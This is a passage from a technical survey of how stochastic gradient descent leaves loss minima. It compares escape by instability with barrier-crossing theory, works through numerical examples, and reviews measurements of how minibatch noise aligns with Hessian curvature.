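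For k = 1, the theorem compares the sharpest direction with all the others combined. If 100 directions had equal curvature, the ratio of the others to the sharpest would be 99. In the two-parameter bowl it is 0.01, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there. The contrast with GD becomes large only when many directions have curvatures not far below the largest.

It also depends on the noise being roughly proportional to curvature. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that within fully connected layers the noise is approximately proportional to curvature for squared error, but grows faster for cross-entropy, as a power of curvature between 1 and 2. If the noise grew as λ² across all directions, the shares of loss energy far above the threshold would be proportional to λ³ instead of λ², so the sharpest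 directions would have a larger share.

### The thousand-direction example under SGD

The GD example had one direction with curvature 1 and 999 with curvature 0.1. The figures below are calculated from the recursion, not measured in training runs, and assume that the noise covariance is exactly (2L/B)·G.

The sum of the squared curvatures is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so ‖G‖_F is about 3.3. Wang and Wu's simulations of SGD used η = 1.2/‖G‖_F, which is about 0.36 here. This is far below GD's limit of 2, so GD would return to the minimum. For SGD with a batch size of one, let s be the combined energy of the 999 flatter directions. The recursion becomes

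- e₁ → 0.538e₁ + 0.131s
- s → 1.309e₁ + 2.238s

If the displacement is initially all along the sharp direction, that direction holds 29% of the average loss energy after one step, 11% after two, and 8% after three. Its share then settles at about 7%, with the other 93% in the flatter directions, and the average loss grows by a factor of 2.3 per step. If the starting displacement is small, the proportions therefore settle before the quadratic approximation fails.

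The flatter directions dominate only as a group. Each holds about 0.09% of the loss energy, and the sharpest direction holds 73 times as much as any one of them. Even in squared distance, the sharpest direction exceeds each of them by a factor of seven. "SGD escapes along flat directions" is therefore a misleading summary, because the sharpest direction still has the largest average displacement of any single direction.

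As a group, however, the flatter directions dominate more strongly than the theorem requires. The ratio D is 13.7, compared with 9.99 from the sums of squared curvatures, because the flatter directions keep more of their energy from step to step. Measured by squared distance, the ratio P is 137. If the noise instead grew as λ², with the same strength along the sharpest direction, the λ³ rule would give that direction half of the loss energy at learning rates well above the threshold.

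### Batch size connects SGD to GD

In this comparison, GD and SGD differ in learning rate as well as in noise. Fixing the learning rate at 2.1, just above GD's limit, isolates the effect of the batch size. These are again calculations from the recursion, for a data set much larger than any of the batches:

| Batch size | Growth in average loss per step | Sharpest direction's share of loss energy | Sharpest direction's share of squared distance |
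|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 49 | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | × 5.5 | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | × 1.33 | 37.4% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | × 1.21 | 92.5% | 55.4% |
| Full batch (GD) | × 1.21 | 100% | 100% |

With small batches, almost all the growth comes from noise, and the loss energy is split among the directions nearly in proportion to λ², which would give the sharpest direction 9.1%. With large batches, the GD part of the update dominates. The change comes at a batch size of about 70, where the sharp direction and the flatter group would grow equally fast if each received noise only from its own displacement.

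The two measures, loss energy and squared distance, change at different rates with batch size. At a batch size of 1,000, SGD looks almost the same as GD in loss energy, but the flatter directions still account for 45% of the squared distance. An experiment that measured only distance could therefore show a clear difference between SGD and GD even when the sharpest direction causes nearly all of the rise in loss.

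### The learning rate at which SGD becomes unstable

The boundary between stability and instability is at ρ = 1, where the average squared displacement neither grows nor shrinks. Since 1 − (1 − ηλ)² equals ηλ(2 − ηλ), the condition that the shares add up to 1 becomes

(η/B) × [sum over i of λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ)] = 1.

The minimum is mean-square stable if the left side is below 1 and every ηλᵢ is below 2. If the left side is above 1, SGD leaves the minimum.

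*High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (Agarwala and Pennington, 2024) derives the same expression by following the errors on the training examples rather than the parameters. The equations for the average squares and products of those errors give a number K, the *noise kernel norm*, which is 0 for full-batch training and 1 where noise makes training unstable. For many examples and parameters and relatively small batches, K simplifies to the left side of the formula. In a linear regression with 100 examples, 120 parameters and a batch size of 5, the loss after 10,000 steps diverged where K was above 1, as predicted. The paper's measurements of K in networks come from full training runs.

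When every ηλᵢ is small, the formula reduces further, to η × (sum of the curvatures) = 2B. The threshold for SGD with small batches therefore depends on the sum of all the curvatures, while GD's depends only on the largest. For the thousand-direction example, the full formula gives:

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate | Sharpest direction's share of loss energy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
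| 1 | 0.020 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.72 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 89% |

The limit rises in proportion to the batch size at first, then levels off at GD's limit of 2. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD (2023)* gives an exact stability condition for interpolating minima without using the decoupling step. It shows that the stable learning rates form an interval whose upper end changes monotonically with the batch size.

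The escape pattern in the last column differs from the one in Wang and Wu's theorem. At the threshold, the share of direction i is ηλᵢ/[B(2 − ηλᵢ)]. Dividing by the curvature λᵢ gives a squared displacement proportional to 1/(2 − ηλᵢ), which is nearly the same for every direction where ηλᵢ is small. At a batch size of one, SGD just above the threshold therefore moves about equally far, on average, along all 1,000 directions.

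The theorem applies only at much higher learning rates. The coupling term alone multiplies the total loss by η²‖G‖_F²/B at each step, so SGD must be unstable if η‖G‖_F exceeds √B. Wu and colleagues similarly proved that, at a stable minimum, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian is at most √(B/μ₀)/η, where μ₀ is a lower limit on the alignment. This limit on sharpness therefore does not depend on the number of parameters or examples. In the thousand-direction example with a batch of one, this test detects instability only above η = 0.30, 15 times the actual threshold. Between these two learning rates, the flatter directions hold an even larger share of the loss energy than the λ² rule predicts, but escape can be slow. At twice the actual threshold, the average loss grows by less than 1% per step.

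The formula is less reliable when there are few directions. In the two-example bowl with a batch of one, it gives a limit of 0.97, but the exact recursion gives 1.82. The full gradient there is as large as the individual gradients, so leaving out ∇L∇Lᵀ greatly overstates the noise. Agarwala and Pennington warn that the simplified formulas instead understate the noise in their setting. This error is largest when the curvatures are widely spread or when individual eigenvectors are concentrated on a few training examples.

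### Average and typical runs

The results so far are averages over many runs, and a few extreme runs can dominate an average. For example, a one-parameter model might have curvature 1 on nine examples in ten and curvature 10 on the rest. At η = 0.5 and a batch size of one, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.5 with probability 0.9 and by −4 with probability 0.1. The average squared displacement grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.825 per step, and after 20 steps is about 168,000 times its starting value. But the median run draws only two high-curvature examples and ends 16,384 times closer to the minimum than it began. Only about one run in 400 ends farther from the minimum than it started.

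This minimum is not mean-square stable, yet SGD almost always converges to it. In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a stability test that reflects the typical run. For a single direction with random curvature h, SGD converges in probability exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. The logarithm reduces the influence of rare large steps. Here the average is −0.49, so in a typical run the distance to the minimum is multiplied by about 0.6 per step. The paper is mainly about saddle points where the noise vanishes, but the same analysis covers interpolating minima.

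With many directions, the test uses the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the distance from the minimum. Ziyin and colleagues showed that linearized SGD converges in probability if the exponent is negative and does not if it is positive. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) proves a related result for SGD without linearization. If the exponent is negative, SGD with a batch of one, started at random, has a positive probability of converging to a minimum in any given neighborhood of the original minimum. If the exponent is positive, SGD has zero probability of converging to any minimum close enough to the original. The theorem covers regression problems and requires a "regular" minimum, which excludes the perpendicular examples above, among other cases.

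Mean-square stability is the stricter requirement, but there are even stricter ones. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks (2021)* defines stability for any power of the distance, and higher powers give extreme runs even more weight. The Lyapunov exponent describes typical behavior better, but is hard to calculate because it depends on long products of random matrices. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks (2025)*, using it beyond local stability is also difficult.

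For the thousand-direction example, the distinction probably matters little at the learning rates used above. With a batch of one, a step on example i changes the squared distance from an interpolating minimum, in the linearized dynamics, by

ηrᵢ²(η|gᵢ|² − 2).

If |gᵢ|² is above 2/η for every example, no step in any run can bring SGD closer to the minimum. The average of |gᵢ|² equals the sum of the curvatures, 100.9, while 2/η is only 5.5 at η = 0.36, so nearly every run must leave unless the examples have extremely unequal gradients. In the two-example bowl, |gᵢ|² is 1.1 for both examples, so no step reduces the distance to the minimum when η is above 2/1.1 = 1.82, and no step increases it when η is below that value. The threshold is therefore the same for a typical run as for the average over runs.

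A typical run can still differ in direction from the average over runs. D divides one average by another, so the runs that have moved farthest count most. With a batch of one, the latest example also strongly affects where a run is, and the sharpest direction's share will fluctuate from step to step. Wang and Wu's theorem doesn't bound the spread or the median of that share.

A recent experiment suggests that calculations with average squares become less reliable as minibatch noise grows, which is also where SGD should differ most from GD. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters at finite learning rates, assuming a roughly Gaussian distribution. The equations were tested on 256 copies of a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, all starting from the same partly trained state. The predicted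 total variance was within 10% of the measured value at low and moderate noise. With smaller batches, the errors increased as the distribution of losses across the copies developed heavier tails. These runs were not escapes from a minimum.

### Zero-curvature directions

In the recursion, the parameters do not move along zero-curvature directions, because neither the gradient nor the noise has a component there. All the growth described above is across the valley, in directions where the loss rises.

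Wang and Wu use the curved valley L = w₂²/[2(w₁² + 1)] to illustrate the value of escaping along flat directions, but it is not an example of their theorem. Each minimum has only one direction of positive curvature, so with k = 1 there is no flatter direction left to compare, and the theorem's ratio is zero. Movement along w₁ comes from the gradient's dependence on w₂², which linearization discards. A similar effect carried GD along the valley floor in the earlier example, where the curvature changed from place to place.

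## Theory of SGD crossing a barrier: how noise shape and boundary set the direction

Barrier crossing, the other way SGD can leave a minimum, has a long-established theory in physics and chemistry. When applied to SGD, this theory usually predicts that escape is more likely along sharp directions, which seems to contradict the instability theory.

### From Kramers to the quasi-potential

In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated the average time that a particle shaken by heat takes to move from one energy well to another. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) restates the problem with a loss function in place of the energy. In one dimension, with noise of constant strength, the escape rate is

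(1/2π) × √(λₐ|λ_b|) × exp(−ΔL/T).

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature (the strength of the noise), λₐ is the curvature at the minimum, and λ_b is the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. Kramers' method divides the flow of probability over the top by the amount of probability in the well. The exponential matters most: if the barrier is ten times T, it is about 1/22,000, and halving the temperature reduces it to about 1/485,000,000.

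In more than one dimension, there is also the question of where the particle gets out. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a general answer, which Slyman, Simper and colleagues (2024), in *Most probable escape paths in perturbed gradient systems*, summarize. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, apply it to SGD. For small learning rates, they approximate SGD by a continuous random motion:

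dθ = −∇L dt + √ε·C^½ dW, with ε = η/B.

C is the noise covariance for a batch size of one, W is Brownian motion, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. Without noise, the parameters would move at velocity −∇L. To follow any other path, they need the noise to supply the difference, and the theory assigns the path a cost:

½ ∫ (velocity + ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (velocity + ∇L) dt.

The *action* of a path measures how hard it is for the noise to move SGD along it. Moving downhill with the gradient adds no action, and moving uphill adds less in directions where the noise is strong. The *quasi-potential* φ(θ) is the smallest action of any path from the minimum to θ.

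As ε shrinks, the average exit time grows roughly as exp(φ/ε), where φ is evaluated at its lowest point on the boundary. If there is only one such point, the probability of leaving near it approaches 1, because a small difference in φ becomes a huge difference in probability. If φ is 0.1 higher at one exit than at another, the exit with the higher φ is about 22,000 times less likely at ε = 0.01, and e¹⁰⁰ times less likely at ε = 0.001.

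When the noise is equally strong in all directions (C is the identity matrix), the most likely path uphill retraces the path of gradient descent in reverse. Its action, a measure of how unlikely the path is, equals twice the rise in the loss, so the parameters leave over the lowest pass, regardless of the curvatures at the minimum. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses the same least-action principle to estimate how long SGD takes to reach the global minimum through a series of such transitions.

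Hu and colleagues assume that C is invertible everywhere, which means noise acts in every direction at every point. This assumption rules out interpolating minima, where the noise vanishes. It also rules out zero-curvature directions if the noise is aligned with curvature, unless the theory leaves those directions out.

### A bowl whose noise depends on curvature

The quasi-potential has a simple formula in a bowl where the noise covariance is C = H^α, with H the Hessian. The noise variance along each eigenvector of H is then λ^α, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The noise is equal in all directions when α = 0 and proportional to curvature when α = 1.

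Consider one direction with curvature λ. Retracing gradient descent means moving uphill at speed λw. Since the gradient pulls the parameters back at the same speed, the noise must supply 2λw. The cost per unit of time is ½(2λw)²/λ^α, and adding it up from the bottom to w gives λ^(1−α)w². The costs along the eigenvectors add, so

φ(θ) = θᵀH^(1−α)θ.

This satisfies the equation that Hu and colleagues derive for the quasi-potential. The table gives the effort for a sharp direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01, for two definitions of leaving:

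| Noise exponent | Distance of 1, sharp | Distance of 1, flat | Loss of ½, sharp | Loss of ½, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

If leaving a minimum means reaching a fixed distance from it, SGD with equal noise in all directions is most likely to leave along the flattest one, because the gradient pulls it back least there. At ε = 0.1, it is about 20,000 times likelier to leave along the flat direction than the sharp one. Noise proportional to the curvature λ exactly cancels this advantage, and noise that grows as λ² makes the sharp direction likelier.

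Reaching a loss of ½ takes a displacement of 1 along the sharp direction but 10 along the flat one. With the boundary at this loss, escape has no preferred direction if the noise is equal in all directions, but strongly favors the sharpest direction if the noise is proportional to curvature. The same SGD process at the same minimum can therefore have no preferred direction or a very strongly preferred one, depending only on where the boundary is.

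At α = 1, the effort is the squared distance from the minimum, so SGD leaves at the nearest point of the boundary, even if that point lies in a flat direction. At higher α, SGD leaves through a pass in a flat direction only if it is closer than the pass in a sharp direction by some margin. At α = 1.5, in the middle of the range that Zhang and colleagues found for cross-entropy, it must be less than a third as far away.

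The path to the exit can also start in a different direction from the exit. Suppose the minimum is at the origin and the only pass lies near x = 1, y = 1, with curvature 1 along x and 0.01 along y. Gradient descent from the pass would quickly remove the displacement in x and then creep down along y. SGD's most likely escape path reverses this, covering 98% of the distance along y before the first tenth of the distance along x, then turning sharply. Displacement measured early in this escape would lie along the flat direction, but at the pass it would be an equal mixture of flat and sharp. Slyman and colleagues proved that if the average motion includes a slight rotation as well as descent, the most likely escape path generally bends away from the reversed descent path.

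### An example in which only the noise matters

Hu and colleagues give an example with no difference in curvature at all. Their loss is x₁² + x₂², and leaving means reaching a distance of 1 from the minimum. The noise variance is μ along x₁ and 2 − μ along x₂, so the total stays the same while μ changes its shape. The quasi-potential is

φ = 2[x₁²/μ + x₂²/(2 − μ)].

At μ = 1, the effort φ is 2 everywhere on the boundary, so no exit is favored. As μ approaches 2, φ falls to about 1 at the two boundary points on the x₁-axis, which become the preferred exits. At ε = 0.1, this drop reduces the exponential factor in the average exit time from e²⁰ to e¹⁰.

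In a simulation with μ = 1.9999, the parameters had left the disk after 140,000 iterations, moving mainly along x₁. With μ = 1, they were still inside the disk and spread more evenly. Hu and colleagues use artificial noise and show only individual runs, so the simulation illustrates the formula but doesn't test it on minibatch noise.

A second example has two round valleys of equal depth and curvature, separated by a plateau. The noise is very uneven in the first valley and almost equal in all directions in the second. The simulated parameters moved from the first valley to the second, and a run that started in the second stayed there. SGD can therefore end up in one minimum rather than another because of the noise alone, even if neither is flatter.

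### An escape rate that depends on curvature along the path

Xie and colleagues extended Kramers' formula to noise proportional to curvature. They take C to be equal to the Hessian near the minimum, and use the absolute values of the curvatures near the saddle point. The average escape time is then

(2π/|λ_b|) × exp{(2BΔL/η) × [s/λₐ + (1 − s)/|λ_b|]},

where λₐ and λ_b are now the curvatures along the escape direction at the minimum and at the saddle. The number s is between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. It appears because the noise changes on the way up. Xie and colleagues use one temperature, ηλₐ/2B, for the first part of the climb and another, η|λ_b|/2B, for the rest.

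Suppose 2BΔL/η is 10, both curvatures have magnitude 1, and s is ½. The exponent is then 10. Halving the curvature at the minimum raises the exponent to 15, which makes escape about 150 times slower. Doubling the batch size instead raises it to 20, which makes escape about 22,000 times slower. Because curvature appears in the exponent, Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favors flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones. If the noise were equal in all directions, curvature would affect only the factor in front of the exponential.

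The formula assumes a given escape direction, but we can also use it to compare passes. If two passes have the same height and the same curvature at the top, SGD takes the one whose direction is sharper at the minimum. Xie and colleagues infer that which minimum SGD selects depends mainly on the few directions of highest curvature. They ignore motion in directions with almost no curvature.

*Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime* (Ibayashi and Imaizumi, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that SGD has first settled into a steady distribution around the minimum. Its exponent contains λ₁^(−½) instead of 1/λ₁ because its path cost uses C^(−½) where the standard formula has C⁻¹. With the standard cost, noise proportional to curvature gives 1/λ₁, which agrees with Xie and colleagues.

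Xie and colleagues tested their formula on a 10-dimensional Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test surface with many minima and known saddle points, and on small networks with ten hidden units, trained on four data sets. They repeated each escape 100 times. As predicted, the logarithm of the average escape time increased linearly with the batch size, with 1/η and with the inverse of the sharpness. The correlations on the test function were above 0.99.

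The network results are weaker evidence for barrier crossing because the saddle points were unknown. Xie and colleagues counted a run as escaped once any parameter had moved more than 0.05 from its trained value, which put the boundary at the edge of a fixed box. A bowl with no saddle point would show the same dependence on batch size and learning rate, since reaching the edge of the box takes finite effort there too. To vary the sharpness, they rescaled the whole landscape and shrank the box to match. This changes every curvature by the same factor, so it cannot show that escape time depends specifically on the curvature along the escape direction. They recorded only escape times, not the direction in which SGD left the box.

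The theory also requires weak noise. Xie and colleagues suggest that the barrier should be at least six times the temperature. At η = 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the barrier must then be at least 0.00023 times the curvature, which is a fairly mild condition. They report that the theory agreed well with escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 iterations.

### Why the ratio of losses matters

Xie and colleagues assume that the noise depends on the curvature but not on the current loss. For squared error, however, the noise near a minimum is approximately twice the current loss times the Hessian, divided by the batch size. Mori and colleagues showed that this dependence on the loss changes the exponential law into a power law.

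The path cost explains why. When the parameters retrace gradient descent along an eigenvector, each small rise dL in the loss costs 2dL/λ if the noise variance is λ. If the variance is 2Lλ, the cost is dL/(λL). Adding this up from the loss L* at the minimum to the loss Lₛ at the saddle gives

(1/λ) × log(Lₛ/L*).

The effort therefore depends on the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference. As the loss rises, the noise gets stronger, so each further rise is easier than the one before. Mori and colleagues derived the result by changing the speed of the clock so that time passes faster where the loss is higher. On this new clock, SGD behaves like a particle with constant noise that descends the logarithm of the loss, and Kramers' formula applies. Their escape rate is

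(1/2π) × √(λₐ|λ_b|) × (Lₛ/L*)^−(B/(ηλₐ) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of directions with sizable curvature.

Two barriers of the same height can therefore have very different escape rates. With B/(ηλₐ) = 10 and n = 2, the exponent is −10. The power is then about 1/1,000 if the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but about 1 in 10²⁰ if it rises from 0.001 to 0.101. At an interpolating minimum, L* is zero and so is the escape rate, which is correct because SGD has no noise there. The usual exponential formula wrongly gives a positive rate.

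To find the escape direction, Mori and colleagues assume that the Hessian has n sizable curvatures, that the rest are vanishingly small, and that SGD is frozen along those flat directions. They also assume that the n eigenvectors stay the same throughout the valley. Treating a direction as frozen is reasonable when its curvature is zero, but less so when its curvature is low but positive. In the thousand-direction example, with one curvature of 1 and 999 of 0.1, ignoring the 999 flatter directions would leave out 99% of the sum of the curvatures, which largely determines whether SGD is stable with small batches.

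Both groups also assume that the most probable path follows an eigenvector of the Hessian at every point. The path to the pass at x = 1, y = 1 already violates this assumption. The assumption is even less safe when the noise depends on the loss, because displacement along a sharp direction then strengthens the noise along the flat ones. For example, let the curvatures be 1 and 0.01, with L* = 0.005. Moving a distance of 1 straight along the flat direction has an action of 69, where a lower action means a more probable path. The parameters can reach the same point with an action below 16 by first moving a distance of 1 along the sharp direction, staying there while the stronger noise pushes them along the flat one, and then letting the sharp displacement decay. Exiting along the sharp direction at the same distance still has the lowest action, 4.6, but the coupling between directions that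 drives escape by instability also lowers the action of flat displacement here.

Mori and colleagues tested their predicted escape rate on linear regression with random labels and on a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. For each, they measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, averaged over 100 runs. The results matched the predicted exponents. The regression problem has no barrier and its curvatures are nearly equal, so it tests the power law but not the direction.

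Mori and colleagues first trained the network until its loss leveled off at about 0.035, then restarted SGD with a batch size of 10 and several learning rates. The time to reach the threshold followed a power law. The exponent matched the prediction when they used the largest curvature, 95.6, and n = 9, but they chose n = 9 because it gave agreement, after estimating from the curvatures that n was around 10. The power law is therefore better supported than the exact exponent. The match using the largest curvature is consistent with escape along the sharpest direction, which a loss threshold should favor, but they did not measure the direction.

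### Escape in a single jump

These theories assume roughly Gaussian noise. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large values are far more common than a Gaussian allows, one step can carry SGD out of a valley. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, explain that the exit time then grows only as a power of 1/η and depends on the valley's width instead of its barrier height. The direction would depend on where the large jumps point and how near the edge is. If gradient clipping limits the length of each step, SGD needs several jumps, and the number depends on the valley's width divided by the limit. Researchers disagree about whether minibatch noise has heavy tails. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported them in an image classifier, and *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic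 Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that larger batches made little difference. Xie and colleagues objected that this method pools the noise of all parameters into one distribution, which can look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. When they compared minibatches instead, the noise looked Gaussian for batches larger than 16. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also found no heavy tails in randomly initialized image classifiers and had to add them artificially, while *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) points out that images have bounded pixel values, which rules out infinite tails. Recent reports of heavy tails come mainly from language models. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) found results consistent with a tail index of about 1.5 (any value below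 2 implies infinite variance), and *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated 1.18 to 1.27 for some layers of a 287-million-parameter model. The second estimate pools many parameters, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the 2019 method, so Xie and colleagues' objection applies to both.

### Why the two theories seem to disagree

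In the thousand-direction example, instability at a batch size of one put 93% of the average loss energy in the flatter directions. The barrier theory seems to predict the opposite, with almost every exit along the sharp direction. When noise is proportional to curvature, reaching a loss of ½ takes an effort of 1 along the sharp direction and 10 along any other.

Much of the disagreement comes from the limit of very weak noise. Suppose the minimum is stable and the noise has a constant covariance equal to the Hessian divided by B. In the continuous approximation, SGD then settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance ε/2 in every direction. On average, the sharp direction holds only 1% of the loss energy, because there are 999 others. The next table describes the moments when the loss happens to be ½, calculated from this distribution:

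| η/B | Sharp direction's share of loss energy | Sharp direction's share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 7% |
| 0.005 | 72% | 21% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 63% |

At η/B = 0.02, a loss of ½ is the average, and the displacement is spread over all the directions. At η/B = 0.001, the average loss is 0.025, so a loss of ½ is very rare. It is most likely to come from a single large displacement along the sharp direction. The flatter directions keep fluctuating but contribute little to the rise in loss.

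The number of directions therefore matters much less when the noise is weak. According to Xie and colleagues, the escape rates over different passes add up. If there were one pass in the sharp direction and 999 in flatter directions, all 999 requiring the same effort, escape through the flatter directions would be likelier only if each of those passes required less than 6.9ε more effort than the sharp one. In Wang and Wu's theorem on escape by instability, however, the flatter directions contribute through a plain sum of squared curvatures, and the noise never becomes weak compared with the displacement because the two grow together.

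Step size also matters, because the continuous approximation requires ηλ to be small in every direction. Along an eigenvector with ηλ = 1.9, where GD is still stable, the actual variance is 20 times what the approximation predicts if the noise is constant. Near GD's stability limit, barrier theory therefore underestimates how easily SGD moves along the sharpest direction. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also keeps the steps finite, and finds that SGD near a critical point separates into distinct regimes along different eigenvectors.

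Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025), in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, offer a way to connect the two theories. They study the average time SGD with a fixed learning rate takes to reach a distance R from the minimum of a quadratic loss, assuming that some noise persists at the minimum itself. This time grows as a power of R if the Lyapunov exponent is negative, so that a typical run contracts, but only as the logarithm of R if the exponent is positive.

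The earlier one-parameter example, in which each step multiplies the displacement by 0.5 or −4, falls in the first group. With a little noise added at the minimum, the exit time grows roughly as the distance to the power 1.35, so getting ten times as far takes about 22 times as long. In the second group, getting ten times as far takes only a fixed number of extra steps. Rhee and colleagues note that most other theories of exit time study a different limit, in which the learning rate shrinks toward zero.

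Mori's escape rate fits this pattern. If n directions share the same curvature λ, the loss grows as R², and the exit time in Mori's formula grows as R to the power 2B/(ηλ) + 2 − n. The power falls by one with each additional direction and reaches zero when n = 2B/(ηλ) + 2. Mori and colleagues conclude that the minimum is unstable beyond this point, and the Lyapunov exponent of their equation changes sign there too. The simplified mean-square test from the previous section gives a limit of 2B/(ηλ), only two directions lower. With η = 0.1, B = 10 and λ = 10, the limits are 22 and 20. The theories of barrier crossing and instability therefore give nearly the same threshold if the barrier-crossing theory includes all the directions and noise that grows with the loss.

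The remaining difference is the definition of leaving. Wang and Wu describe how the average loss energy is divided as the displacement grows, and their result needs no boundary. Barrier theories describe only the moment when SGD crosses a boundary. An experiment needs a stopping rule, and under weak noise proportional to curvature, that rule largely determines the observed escape direction. Stopping at a loss threshold selects for sharp directions, while stopping at a fixed distance does not.

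## Measurements: how closely minibatch noise follows curvature

In both theories, the escape direction depends on how fast noise strength increases with curvature. To measure this, researchers hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of each training example's loss, and project these gradients onto the eigenvectors of the Hessian. They compare the average squared component along each eigenvector with the curvature in that direction.

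Wang and Wu define αₖ as the average squared component of the individual gradients along the k-th eigenvector, divided by twice the loss. If the squared-error formula Σ ≈ (2L/B)·G is right, the ratio αₖ/λₖ is 1 in every direction. In the two-example bowl at (1, 0), the individual gradients are (1, 0.32) and (1, −0.32). Their squared components average 1 along x and 0.1 along y, and twice the loss is 1, so the α values are 1 and 0.1, equal to the two curvatures.

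Like Wang and Wu's measure, this calculation does not subtract the full gradient, so it overstates the noise in the bowl. The error is much smaller when there are thousands of examples whose gradients mostly cancel.

### Linear regression and image classifiers

Wang and Wu first tested linear regression with 10,000 input dimensions and either 1,250 or about 74 training examples, far fewer than their theorem on directional alignment requires. At randomly drawn parameters, the ratio was close to 1 along every eigenvector. But a departure from proportionality would be hard to see in this test, because the curvatures span only a narrow range. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so random-matrix theory puts the largest curvature at about 4.4 times the smallest nonzero one with 1,250 examples, and about 1.4 times with 74.

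They also measured loss alignment, the total effect of the noise on the loss relative to the formula, in a four-layer linear network and a two-layer ReLU network. It stayed close to 1 regardless of network size, even though their theorem on two-layer networks excludes ReLU units.

In two small networks on CIFAR-10 images, one convolutional with 43,072 parameters and one fully connected with 219,200, the ratios stayed bounded in all the directions measured but fluctuated more. Wang and Wu drew the parameters of these networks from a Gaussian distribution instead of training them, so the errors were probably large. When errors are large, the matrix G, whose eigenvectors they used, approximates the Hessian poorly, so the result is only indirect evidence about curvature.

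The most relevant test used two trained networks, a ResNet-38 with about 560,000 parameters and a VGG-13 with about 610,000. Wang and Wu trained both until the loss fell below 0.0001, where G should be close to the Hessian. The noise was still stronger in sharper directions, but they report that the ratio of noise to curvature was "significantly larger" than in the small networks. Their plots scale the noise strengths and the curvatures so that each set adds up to 1, which hides any overall difference in size. The scaling also means that noise above the prediction in some directions must be balanced by noise below it in others.

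Wang and Wu suggest that these larger ratios are consistent with their theory, because a one-sided bound on alignment requires fewer training examples than a two-sided one. But the escape theorem assumes both an upper and a lower bound on alignment. If the sharp directions receive ten times as much noise as the formula predicts and the flatter ones do not, the ratio of flat to sharp loss energy that the theorem guarantees falls about tenfold.

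The data and the method of calculation limit the result further. The networks in this test distinguished only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The number of strong noise directions is usually close to the number of classes, so a two-class network has few in which to check alignment. To save computation, Wang and Wu estimated the k leading eigenvectors from only 2k randomly chosen images, a sample size they found sufficient after trying several. Even so, the estimates of the flatter eigenvectors probably depend heavily on which images were sampled, and the method leaves out every direction beyond the first k.

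### Matching directions, different sizes

Minibatch noise and curvature can be strongest in the same directions but differ in size there. In *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, all with ten classes and cross-entropy loss. The ten sharpest directions of the Hessian soon spanned almost the same space as the ten strongest directions of the individual gradients, and did so for the rest of training. But on the harder problems, the largest eigenvalues of the gradient matrix at convergence were at least ten times smaller than those of the Hessian. On an easy synthetic problem, the gradient matrix's largest eigenvalues almost vanished while the curvature remained.

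This is awkward for a common argument that noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, which Xie and colleagues used in their theory of barrier crossing. With cross-entropy, the loss on an example is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Differentiating twice and averaging gives

H = F − R,

where F is the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ, known as the empirical Fisher matrix, and R is the average of ∇²qᵢ/qᵢ. If the labels were random draws from the model's own probabilities, R would average to zero. The Hessian would then equal F, and the noise covariance near a minimum would be approximately H/B.

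But the labels in a training set are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the condition could then hold only if the model gave every correct label a probability of 1. A softmax classifier reaches that only in the limit of infinitely large weights, so the argument fails for any network trained in practice.

The gap can be large in logistic regression, one of the examples that Li and colleagues work through. An example with input x contributes (1 − q)²xxᵀ to F and q(1 − q)xxᵀ to the Hessian. The approximation gets worse as the model fits its data better. The two contributions are equal at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.99 the factors are 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the contribution to the Hessian is 99 times as large.

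### Noise as an average of squared curvatures

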